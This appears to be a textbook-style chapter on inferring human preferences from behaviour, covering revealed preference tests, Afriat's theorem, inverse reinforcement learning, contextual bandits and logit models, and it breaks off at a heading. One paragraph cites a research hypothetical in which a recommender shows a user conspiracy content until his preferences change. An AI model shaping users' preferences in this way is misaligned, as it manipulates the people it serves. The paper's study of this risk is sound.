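# Learning human preferences from behaviour: revealed preference, models of the human, and contextual bandits

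## What does it mean to learn someone's preferences from their behaviour?

Learning preferences from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists do it with shopping records, robotics researchers with recordings of people performing a task, and internet companies with clicks. The methods have different names in different fields, but they share a good deal of mathematics, and *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, covers much of it as one subject. Behaviour provides plenty of evidence, because people make choices all day but rarely fill in questionnaires about their tastes. However, a choice depends not only on taste but also on what was available, how the options looked, and whether the person was paying attention.

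Suppose a viewer, Nora, opens a streaming service on ten evenings and picks one film each time. She picks a comedy seven times and a documentary three times. She may well prefer comedies, but that doesn't follow from these ten choices alone.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that scholars in different disciplines use the word differently. The definition used here leaves open the reason for the ranking, so Nora may rank comedies higher out of pleasure, habit or tiredness. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose when other options were available. A stated preference is one the person reports when asked. If Nora tells a friend that she likes documentaries best, her stated preference seems to conflict with what she chooses to watch in the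 evenings.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Giving comedies 2 and documentaries 1 represents a preference for comedies, and so does giving them 200 and 1, since only the order counts. The size of the gap matters when a method uses it to predict how often a person will pick the worse option. A reward function is a utility function for sequences of actions that gives a number to each step. On a car journey, each stretch of road might get a number, and the value of the whole route would be their sum.

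A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Both people and machines have policies. For example, the policy "choose a comedy with probability 0.7, whatever the evening" fits Nora's record. It describes what she does but not what she wants.

Inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how their preferences produce what they do, including their mistakes.

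### Running the assumption backwards

Every method in this field takes a record of behaviour and a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, then works backwards to find preferences that would have produced the record. The result depends heavily on the model. If Nora always picks the kind of film she ranks higher, both kinds are on offer every evening, and her ranking never changes, then no strict ranking fits her ten evenings. An observer has to conclude that she is indifferent or that one of those assumptions is false. If she instead usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, and slips less often when the gap is large, the record is evidence of a moderate preference for comedies, and the three documentaries were slips. Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of this sort in AI, makes the probability of choosing an option grow exponentially with its utility. If she likes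 variety, a documentary after a run of comedies is exactly what she wants, and there were no slips. And if she picks what she likes least, the same evenings are evidence that she prefers documentaries.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this pattern into a general recipe. They treat any piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and they assume a rule for how likely each option is under each candidate reward function. Bayes' rule then turns the assumption round:

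P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences, options) × P(preferences)

The last term is what the observer believed before seeing the choice, and the term before it is the behavioural model. Multiplying them and rescaling so the probabilities add up to one gives what the observer should believe afterwards.

The recipe covers behaviour that hardly looks like choosing. Someone who switches off a robot in a panic had two options, to press the button or to leave it alone. Pressing it makes the robot stop where it is, and leaving it alone lets the robot carry on with its plan. To learn from the press, the robot must map each option to what the robot would do as a result, because the reward function scores the robot's actions and not button presses. The press is then evidence that the person prefers the robot stopping to it carrying on with its plan.

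Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the observer often doesn't see the set of options and has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead the observer to infer the wrong preferences. For example, a driver who takes the motorway reveals little about what she thinks of back roads if she didn't know there were any.

### Three approaches in use

The oldest approach is to fit a utility function to observed choices, a programme that the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. It is used mainly in demand analysis, the study of how purchases respond to prices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) uses the supermarket records of 1,055 consumers. The researchers added up the meat and the vegetables that each person bought in a month and calculated the average prices that person paid. This gave them a budget line for every person and month (the combinations the person could have afforded),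 which let them check whether each person's purchases were consistent with one another. Other economists estimate the utility function itself. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) fits one to household purchases of products such as ketchup, yogurt and canned soup in two American cities, Sioux Falls and Springfield. In this model, a product's utility to a household is the household's taste for the product's characteristics, minus the price multiplied by the household's sensitivity to price, plus a random term. Even here, the researchers had to decide what the options were, and they limited every household to the ten most popular products in each category.

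Economists can use such estimates to judge company mergers before they happen. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) sets out a procedure for this. An economist combines the estimated demand with current prices to recover the firms' costs, changes who owns which product in the model, and solves for the prices the merged firm would charge. The economist then uses the same demand estimates to calculate the gain or loss to consumers. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) estimates demand for air travel for this purpose, from fares, distances and the share of nonstop flights. The calculation works only if buyers' preferences stay the same when prices change.

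A second approach specifies a model of the human and then fits its parameters. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) applied the idea to learning from demonstrations, where an expert performs a task and a machine infers what the expert was aiming at. Their example was driving, because a good driver trades off many things at once and it is hard to write down how much each should count.

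Google later did this for route recommendation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted rewards to a road network with some 200 million states, using about 110 million trips. The inputs for each stretch of road included its predicted travel time, length, surface and speed limit. A recommendation counted as a success only if it matched the driver's own route exactly. For car trips worldwide, the learned rewards achieved this about 50% of the time, compared with about 43% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. The model of driver behaviour also affected accuracy. In nine test cities, a method that assumed drivers take the best route matched 46.8% of car trips, while methods that used the same type of reward function but allowed for noisy choices matched about 50%.

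Some of the fitted numbers had nothing to do with drivers' tastes. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a useful road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted reward function gave the gated stretch a large bonus. The bonus was an excellent correction to the map, but it isn't evidence that drivers like gates.

The contextual bandit belongs to the third approach, personalisation. It is an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option using information about the situation and gets feedback only on the option it picked. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an early application, choosing which story to highlight for each visitor to Yahoo's front page. Spotify has used a bandit since March 2025 to set the balance of music and podcasts on its Home page. *Calibrated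 Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The system picks a mix based on the user's past listening, the device, the hour and the day, then records a 1 if the user plays something from the page and a 0 otherwise. In a live test, a podcast was 36.6% more likely to be streamed each time it was shown than under a method that copied each user's average mix over the previous 90 days.

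Reading a bandit's results as preferences assumes a behavioural model, even though the bandit appears to have none. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that much work on recommender systems aims to show people what they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that this is what they find most rewarding. That presumption is a strong behavioural model.

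### Why prediction is not enough

If a machine could predict Nora's choices perfectly, for some purposes there would be no need to ask what lies behind them. A company that wants clicks, for example, needs only to predict clicks. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a bandit at the retailer Target that picks seven of 18 rows of product recommendations and ranks them, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for none. It raised the click-through rate on the website by 4.9%.

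AI researchers usually want more, partly because preferences carry over to new situations better than habits do. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the Google Maps work, a policy for drivers would have to specify a turn at every junction for every possible destination, so its size would grow with the square of the number of places, whereas a reward function needs one number for each stretch of road. Google can compute those numbers once, store them, and use an ordinary search to find the best route to anywhere, including places nobody in the data drove to. The merger economists similarly need to know what people would buy at prices no shop has yet charged.

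The other reason is that people make mistakes, and a perfect prediction includes them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs a model of mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Even a perfect prediction of what Nora will watch doesn't show whether her three documentaries were mistakes. If she chose them by pressing the wrong button on the remote, a good assistant would have offered comedies on those evenings, but if those were the evenings she enjoyed most, it would have offered more documentaries.

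Christiano is not optimistic about finding such a model in general. The usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, doesn't help distinguish what a person wants from the errors they make. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for getting a car from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. That seems fair, since the successes so far come from narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues have a more basic doubt about whether machines should serve preferences at all.

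### What "stable preferences" can mean

All three approaches pool evidence from different moments, which makes sense only if something stays the same over time. Writers often call this the assumption of stable preferences, but the phrase covers three separate claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

Preferences may be stable in the sense that they don't change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first instruction is good evidence only of what she wanted when she gave it, and it isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. Preference drift is change of this kind that comes from causes outside the learning system.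 People learn, reconsider, and get used to what is available to them. Sometimes they change their preferences on purpose, for example by taking up an art form to appreciate it better.

Preferences may also be stable across descriptions and settings. A shopper who picks up mince labelled "80% lean" but leaves an identical pack labelled "20% fat" has a preference that changes with the description, even though no time has passed. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Changes across settings are less troubling. Feijer and colleagues found that the share of podcasts in Spotify listening rises and falls over the day and the week. Someone who wants news at breakfast and music at night has consistent preferences that depend on the hour, and a 90-day average would misdescribe what they want at both times.

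Finally, preferences may be stable in the sense that the system learning them doesn't change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI system can choose whether to show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but if the system shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and wants to see them all the time. A system that checked only whether Bob was getting what he currently wanted would then count him as well served. A change in preferences caused by the learning system's own actions is called induced preference shift.

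Fixing one failure may not fix another. Spotify's bandit takes the hour and the device as inputs, so it can adapt to tastes that vary with the setting. But its training treats each visit as an independent draw, so it does not account for the possibility that today's page changes what the user will like next month.

### What Nora's ten evenings leave open

The count of seven comedies to three documentaries leaves out their order. If the comedies came on the first seven evenings and the documentaries on the last three, Nora's taste may have changed, and the best guess for the eleventh evening is a documentary. If the documentaries came on the third, sixth and ninth evenings, it seems more plausible that she likes variety.

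It also omits her mood. Perhaps she watches comedies after work and documentaries when she is rested. Then she has a clear preference on each kind of evening, and "70% comedy" describes neither.

The record also omits what the service offered Nora. Suppose that on four of the seven evenings she chose a comedy, the front page showed only comedies. Those four choices are no evidence of how she ranks the two kinds of film, and the other six split three to three. If the service filled the page with comedies because she picked one on the first evening, then the record partly reflects the service's decisions rather than her taste.

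## When can a record of choices be explained by one fixed utility function?

Nora's record left out what the streaming service offered her. Shopping records have less of this problem, because prices and total spending show what else the shopper could have bought. In 1938 Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on such records instead of the utility functions economists then used, which nobody could measure. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the basket she bought is "revealed preferred" to the other.

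One purchase can't contradict anything. Several purchases can contradict each other, and economists have worked out exactly when they do.

### Three axioms

Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, if basket A is revealed preferred to a different basket B, then B must never be revealed preferred to A. Suppose an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5 when she could have bought two apples and one pear for 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear for 5 when she could have bought Monday's basket for 4. Each basket is revealed preferred to the other, so her choices violate the axiom.

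Contradictions can also run through a chain. Suppose a café customer has 2 euros a day for one drink.

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | Tea |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | Coffee |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | Juice |

No two of these purchases conflict. For example, on Monday she bought tea when she could have bought coffee, and on Tuesday she bought coffee when she couldn't afford tea. But together the three purchases form a cycle, with tea ranked above coffee, coffee above juice, and juice above tea. The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, rules out cycles of any length. When there are only two goods, the weak axiom is enough to do this.

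The strong axiom is too strict about ties. If apples and pears both cost 1, a shopper might buy two apples and a pear one day and an apple and two pears the next. Both baskets cost 3 on both days, so each is revealed preferred to the other, but she may like them equally. Hal Varian's 1982 generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) allows this. It excludes a cycle only if at least one basket in it was strictly cheaper than the one she bought instead. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that the strong axiom fits a shopper who has a single best basket on every budget, while GARP fits one who may have several.

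### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function, meaning one where more is better, must satisfy GARP, because otherwise some basket would have more utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, so purchases at known prices fit some increasing utility function exactly when they satisfy GARP. A function fits if each basket bought has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded that day. The theorem requires an increasing function because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant one would fit any record, since someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them.

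The theorem also supplies the utility function. Write x_i for the basket in purchase i and p_i for the prices that day. The task is to find a utility level u_i and a positive number λ_i for each purchase, such that every pair of purchases satisfies

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i p_i·(x_j − x_i)

The term p_i·(x_j − x_i) is how much more basket j would have cost than basket i at the prices of purchase i. The number λ_i converts money into utility. So basket j can be better than basket i by no more than its extra cost, converted at that rate, and if basket j was cheaper, it must be worse. When such numbers exist, this utility function fits the record:

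U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases i, of u_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i)

Each purchase sets an upper limit on the utility of every basket. Any basket that cost no more than basket i on day i gets at most u_i. Basket i itself gets exactly u_i, because the inequalities ensure that no other purchase sets a lower limit for it. So no basket she could afford that day has higher utility than the one she bought.

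Take a shopper who responds to prices in the usual way. On Monday, with apples at 1 and pears at 2, he buys three apples and a pear. On Tuesday, with the prices swapped, he buys one apple and three pears. Each basket costs 5, and the other would have cost 7. The inequalities are then

- u_Tue ≤ u_Mon + 2λ_Mon
- u_Mon ≤ u_Tue + 2λ_Tue

Setting both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. The utility of a apples and b pears is then the smaller of a + 2b − 5 and 2a + b − 5. Both of his baskets have utility 0, and everything else he could afford has utility 0 or less.

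But the inequalities also hold if we raise u_Tue to 1, so that he prefers Tuesday's basket, or raise u_Mon to 1 instead, so that he prefers Monday's. He couldn't afford Tuesday's basket on Monday or Monday's on Tuesday, so his purchases don't reveal how he ranks the two. In general, the theorem yields a set of utility functions, and more purchases narrow the set.

For the shopper who bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, the same inequalities become u_Tue ≤ u_Mon − λ_Mon and u_Mon ≤ u_Tue − λ_Tue. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ_Mon − λ_Tue, which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no increasing utility function fits her two purchases.

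A computer can check this quickly, either by searching for cycles or by solving a linear programme with two unknowns per purchase. The theorem does not require the buyer to be human. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to an adversary's radar, treating a drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. The test shows whether the responses are consistent with maximising some utility function, and if they are, the inequalities give candidate functions.

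Afriat's utility function is also continuous and concave, which implies that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. Assuming concavity adds no further restriction, because if any increasing utility function fits the record, a concave one does too. No finite number of ordinary purchases could therefore show that a shopper dislikes mixtures. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, note that this result depends on each good having a fixed price per unit. When the unit price changes with the quantity, requiring a taste for mixtures can be stricter than requiring GARP, and they give a test for this stricter requirement.

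### Measuring how far a record is from consistent

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single slip in a hundred purchases can make a shopper fail. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, now called the critical cost efficiency index. A comparison between two baskets counts only if the rejected one cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no violations remain.

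The shopper who contradicted herself spent 5 each day and passed over a basket that cost 4. At e = 0.9 her budget shrinks to 4.5, but the other basket is still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 her budget shrinks to 4, exactly the cost of the other basket. GARP allows such ties, so her index is 0.8.

The number measures waste. Her choice on Tuesday implies that she prefers two apples and a pear to Monday's basket, and on Monday she could have bought them for 4 instead of the 5 she spent. If her preferences were the same on both days, she could have saved a fifth of her money on Monday and been better off.

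Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that the index can equal 1 even when the record violates GARP. Suppose that on Monday apples and pears each cost 1, and a shopper buys two apples and a pear when she could have bought an apple and two pears for the same total. On Tuesday the price of pears rises to 2, and she buys the apple and two pears for 5 when the other basket would have cost 4. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets even slightly removes Monday's comparison, and therefore the violation.

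Economists have proposed several alternatives, and *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) lists four besides the money pump index. One is based on the largest set of purchases that are consistent with each other. The money pump index measures what a trader could earn from the inconsistency. With the shopper whose index is 0.8, the trader would buy each day's cheaper basket for 4 and sell her the one she wants for 5. Over the two days, the trader would buy and sell the same two baskets and make a profit of 2.

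### How consistent people are

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) with 1,182 adults from a panel built to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online. In each round, they saw a line of possible ways to divide points between a blue and a red account and clicked on one. The computer then picked an account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line set how many points a person had to give up in one account to add a point to the other, and it changed at random from round to round. At the end, the computer chose one round and paid the person 25 cents per point.

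The average index was 0.881. Only 22.8% of the participants had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested for counting someone as close enough to consistent. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the lines at random. These simulated people averaged 0.659, and every one of them violated GARP. So most people are far more consistent than chance, but not fully consistent.

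Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than young ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, and controlling for education, past income, attitudes to risk and several other things hardly changed this. The correlation suggests that the index measures a skill people use outside the experiment, though it can't show that consistency made anyone richer.

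Results from a harder version are similar. In a 2014 experiment by Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv, 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, reanalysed these choices and found that only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP over all 50 rounds, and that the average index was 0.870. They also cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that such indices are highly sensitive to how the experimenter measures them. An index is therefore better evidence about a group than about one person.

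Someone can get a high score and still choose badly. A participant who put every point in the blue account, even when blue was more expensive, would score a perfect 1, because those choices maximise the number of blue points. But the two accounts had equal chances of paying out, so nobody has a good reason to favour the more expensive one. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes another case, a buyer who satisfies GARP but could have saved money by buying the bigger basket when prices were low. The same paper calls exact consistency with GARP "perfect decision-making", which seems too strong.

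### Why the test can be too easy to pass

Someone whose income rises quickly may never violate GARP, whatever she buys. Each year she can afford everything she bought before, but in earlier years she couldn't afford what she buys now, so no cycle can form. A violation is possible only if the budgets cross, and even then it may be unlikely. With the two fruit budgets above, a shopper contradicts herself only if each day's basket lies on the third of that day's budget line that she could also have afforded on the other day. Someone who picked points on the two lines at random would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine.

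One might expect more goods to make the test harder, since the shopper has more trade-offs to get wrong. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove the opposite. They ask what share of all the possible ways of spending the budgets would satisfy GARP. In an example with two budgets, the share is 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three. In general, for a fixed number of purchases and K goods, it is at least

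1 − C·e^(−cK)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, C depends on the number of purchases, and c depends on how prices vary. The share therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that prices keep varying across goods as more are added.

The reason is that every violation contains a cycle, and every cycle contains a step that is unlikely to arise by chance. At that step, the shopper could afford another day's basket even though prices were higher on average, relative to her budget, than on that other day. This is possible only if that other basket is heavily concentrated on the few goods that were relatively cheap. When there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money thinly over all of them, so baskets this concentrated are rare.

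Random choices often pass the test for a fixed utility function when there are many goods. Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers facing prices as varied as those in the grocery records of 2,100 Denver households. More than 90% of the random shoppers passed with ten purchases and nine goods, and 95% passed with 50 purchases and 20 goods. A supermarket sells thousands of products, so passing the test there is almost no evidence of a consistent preference.

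Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming that goods fall into separate groups, so that how someone divides money among foods doesn't depend on what clothes they buy. In a simulation with 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random shoppers passed the ordinary test, but at most 7% passed the stricter test with six groups of four goods. However, a shopper may fail the stricter test just because the assumed groups are wrong.

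Random choice is also just a convenient stand-in for behaviour that doesn't maximise a utility function, and real people who depart from the theory don't choose their baskets at random. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) avoid choosing a stand-in. They calculate how many purchases must be observed to detect, with a given probability, any shopper whose behaviour is at least a given distance from every pattern consistent with utility maximisation. Their calculation requires a known limit on how sharply purchases can respond to prices, which they admit may be hard to establish in practice.

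### A mistake or a change of taste

Afriat's theorem treats all the purchases as the product of one preference, so it assumes that preferences are stable over time. The test doesn't check this assumption separately. The shopper with an index of 0.8 may have made a mistake on one of the two days, or she may have stopped liking pears on Monday night. In the second case she wasted no money, so her index doesn't measure waste.

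Choi and colleagues list framing effects, slips of the mouse and rules of thumb among the possible causes of inconsistent choices. Shifting reference points can also produce preference reversals. Tastes were unlikely to drift during their study, or to be changed by it, because participants made all their choices in one experiment and learned nothing about the outcomes until the end. Over twenty years of purchases, tastes could change in either way.

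Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, turn the problem round and ask for the smallest change of taste that would explain the record. They split utility into a fixed part and a part that varies over time:

utility at time t = v(q) + α_t q_1

Here q is the basket, q_1 is the quantity of the one good whose appeal may change, and α_t is the extra value of each unit of that good at time t. After α_t is added to Afriat's inequalities, a computer finds the values of α_t that satisfy them with the smallest sum of squares.

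We can apply this method by hand to the inconsistent fruit shopper, letting the appeal of apples change. If Monday's α is 0 and utility is measured in units of Monday's money, the smallest α for Tuesday that fits her choices is 2, which equals the price of an apple that day. She therefore bought fruit on Tuesday as if apples were free. At this "virtual price" of zero, Tuesday's basket costs 1 and Monday's would have cost 2, so she no longer passed over anything cheaper and the contradiction disappears.

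The researchers applied this to smoking in Britain between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. The price rise alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group they studied, and explaining it also required some change of taste. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes shifted further away from tobacco in people who had stayed in school past the minimum age than in those who had left. Among heavy smokers, the two education groups did not differ significantly. The survey questioned different households each year, so the researchers had to assume that people kept their rank within their education group, from lightest smoker to heaviest. The estimates are minimums, so tastes may have changed more.

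The paper's most important result for preference learning is a theorem that a change of taste for one good alone can explain any record in which the quantity of that good differs in every purchase. An observer who allows for changing tastes can therefore never conclude from such a record that someone made a mistake, while one who assumes fixed tastes must treat every departure from a single utility function as a mistake. Telling a change of taste from a mistake requires evidence from outside the record. For tobacco, surveys provided some evidence by showing growing awareness that smoking causes heart disease.

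### From explaining old choices to predicting new ones

A utility function that fits every past purchase may still predict the next one badly. Beigman and Vohra (2006) found that if the buyer's utility function could be any increasing function, no number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions. This is because some increasing function will fit almost any record of purchases.

Predictions become possible once the candidate utility functions are restricted. The strongest common restriction is that utility is linear, so each unit of a good always adds the same amount. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) proved in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* that the number of purchases needed to make predictions is then roughly proportional to the number of goods divided by the acceptable error.

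A weaker restriction is that purchases change only gradually with prices and income. Gauthier and colleagues, extending Beigman and Vohra's work, show that a finite number of purchases is enough in this case too, but their upper bound on that number rises steeply with the number of goods. For ten goods, halving the error multiplies the bound by about 8,000, though fewer purchases may be enough. The guarantee covers only new prices drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, so an economist can't rely on it to predict purchases after a merger that moves prices outside their usual range.

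In 2026 researchers began using GARP to train machine-learning models. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising a model during training when its choices violate the axiom. No one has to label the right answers, because the check uses only the model's own choices. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each batch of choices, since GARP requires consistency only within one context.

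Aguiar and Kashaev instead enforced the axiom in the training data. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing random baskets and discarding any that would have created a violation. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, on these shoppers and tested it on the 154 people from the three-asset experiment. Given each person's first 35 choices, the model predicted the ones that followed. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next choice, and 17 to 18% lower over the next five, ten or fifteen.

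The gain is notable because most of these people violate GARP themselves. But the researchers compared the tuned model only with the original and with random baskets, so part of the improvement may come from learning that purchases must add up to the budget. When predicting ten choices ahead, the tuned model did worse than the original for 33 of the 154 people. The tuned model also doesn't produce a utility function for anyone.

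## How is a utility function estimated from noisy choices and sequences of actions?

GARP allows no mistakes, and most people make some, so economists and AI researchers usually build randomness into their models of choice. They then look for the utility function that makes the whole record of choices most probable, rather than asking whether one fits every choice exactly.

### Random utility

In a random utility model, each option's utility is a fixed part plus a random part:

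U(a) = u(a) + ε(a)

The person picks the option with the highest total. The u(a) part stays the same across choices, while the random part ε(a) takes a new value each time. If Nora likes comedies slightly more than documentaries, she will usually pick a comedy, but on some evenings the random part will give a documentary the higher total.

In *Logit*, Train (2003) defines the random part as whatever the researcher doesn't know about the person's utility. If a friend had recommended the documentary, for example, nothing about the choice was random to Nora. Others read the random part as error. One practical option listed in the lecture slides *Preferences and How to Learn Them* is to fit the model, declare the random part a mistake, and optimise the fixed part. The two readings predict the same choices, but an assistant has a reason to steer Nora away from documentaries only if the random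 part is error.

### From random parts to a formula

To turn this into probabilities, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the random parts. The usual choice is the extreme-value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that ε is at most x is

exp(−e^(−βx))

Its curve is a hump with a longer tail on the right. A larger β means less noise, and at β = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.28. Each option gets an independent draw.

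Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets from here to choice probabilities by reducing a choice among many options to a choice between two. Option a wins if it beats the best of its rivals. The best rival's total is at most x only if every rival's total is at most x, so we multiply the rivals' probabilities together. The product is

exp(−e^(−βx) · Σ e^(βu(b))), summing over the rivals b

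This is an extreme-value distribution again, with the same β and a fixed part of

u* = (1/β) ln Σ e^(βu(b))

The whole field of rivals therefore acts like a single option with utility u*. The difference between two independent extreme-value draws with the same β follows a logistic distribution, which gives

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u*))) = e^(βu(a)) / (e^(βu(a)) + e^(βu*))

By the definition of u*, the term e^(βu*) is just the sum of e^(βu(b)) over the rivals. The denominator is then the sum over all the options, including a, and so

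P(a) ∝ e^(βu(a))

Economists call this the logit model. AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the energy of particles has the same form. As β approaches zero, the noise outweighs the preferences and every option becomes equally likely, while as β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option.

The formula came before this derivation. Train recounts that Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, without using random utilities. Jacob Marschak showed a year later that Luce's axiom was consistent with utility maximisation. Anthony Marley then showed that extreme-value noise produces the formula, and in 1974 Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the formula requires such noise.

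With only two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate items from paired comparisons. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains that updating a chess player's Elo rating after a game amounts to one small step in fitting this model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect the model's many derivations in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Having so many derivations makes it a natural default, but isn't evidence that people choose this way.

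### Fitting Nora's ten evenings

Suppose the service offered Nora one comedy and one documentary every evening. Write d for the utility of a comedy minus that of a documentary, and set β = 1. The formula gives her a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of picking the comedy, and the probability of her record is proportional to

p^7 · (1 − p)^3

This is largest at p = 0.7. Then e^d = 0.7/0.3, so d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood.

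With only ten evenings, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.69, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 2.2, so Nora may even mildly prefer documentaries.

More evenings would shrink the interval, but however long the record, choices can reveal only differences in utility multiplied by β. Adding 100 to both utilities would not change the predicted probabilities, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. If β were 2 instead of 1, an advantage of 0.42 would fit exactly as well as 0.85 does now.

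Researchers usually set β to 1 for convenience. Bierlaire warns that this doesn't remove the scale of the noise, which still matters when someone applies the model in a particular context. Suppose a friend of Nora's picks comedies nine times out of ten, which gives them an advantage of about 2.2 with β set to 1. The friend may like comedies more than Nora does, or may just choose more carefully. If Nora starts choosing films while cooking dinner, her β may fall and her choices may move towards half and half, even though her tastes haven't changed.

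Ratios of utilities avoid this problem. Suppose a commuter's choices between trains imply that each euro of the fare lowers utility by 0.3 and each minute of travel lowers it by 0.05. Both numbers contain the unknown β, which cancels when we divide 0.05 by 0.3. The result is that the commuter would pay a sixth of a euro to save a minute, or 10 euros to save an hour.

### Red buses and blue buses

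If we divide the probability of one option by that of another, the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = e^(β(u(a) − u(b)))

No other option appears on the right-hand side. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the axiom Luce started from. It lets a researcher learn how someone ranks two options from their choices in any set that contains both.

It also leads to a well-known absurdity. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. One would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses. But the formula keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers at one to one, and the blue bus must match the red one, so it predicts that only a third of commuters will drive and a third will take each bus.

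The trouble comes from assuming independent random parts. Whatever makes someone want the red bus on a rainy morning makes them want the blue one as well. The nested logit model allows for this by letting similar options share some of their randomness. In the bus example, Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives the share of drivers as

1 / (1 + 2^r)

where r is 1 if the two buses' random parts are independent and approaches 0 as they become the same. The share of drivers rises accordingly from a third to a half. However, the researcher has to decide in advance which options belong together.

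The same problem can distort predictions about Nora. If the service adds a second comedy much like the first, the logit model predicts probabilities in the ratio 7 : 7 : 3, so the documentary's share drops from 30% to about 18%. But if Nora chooses a genre first and then a film, the documentary's share should stay at 30%.

### Letting tastes differ between people

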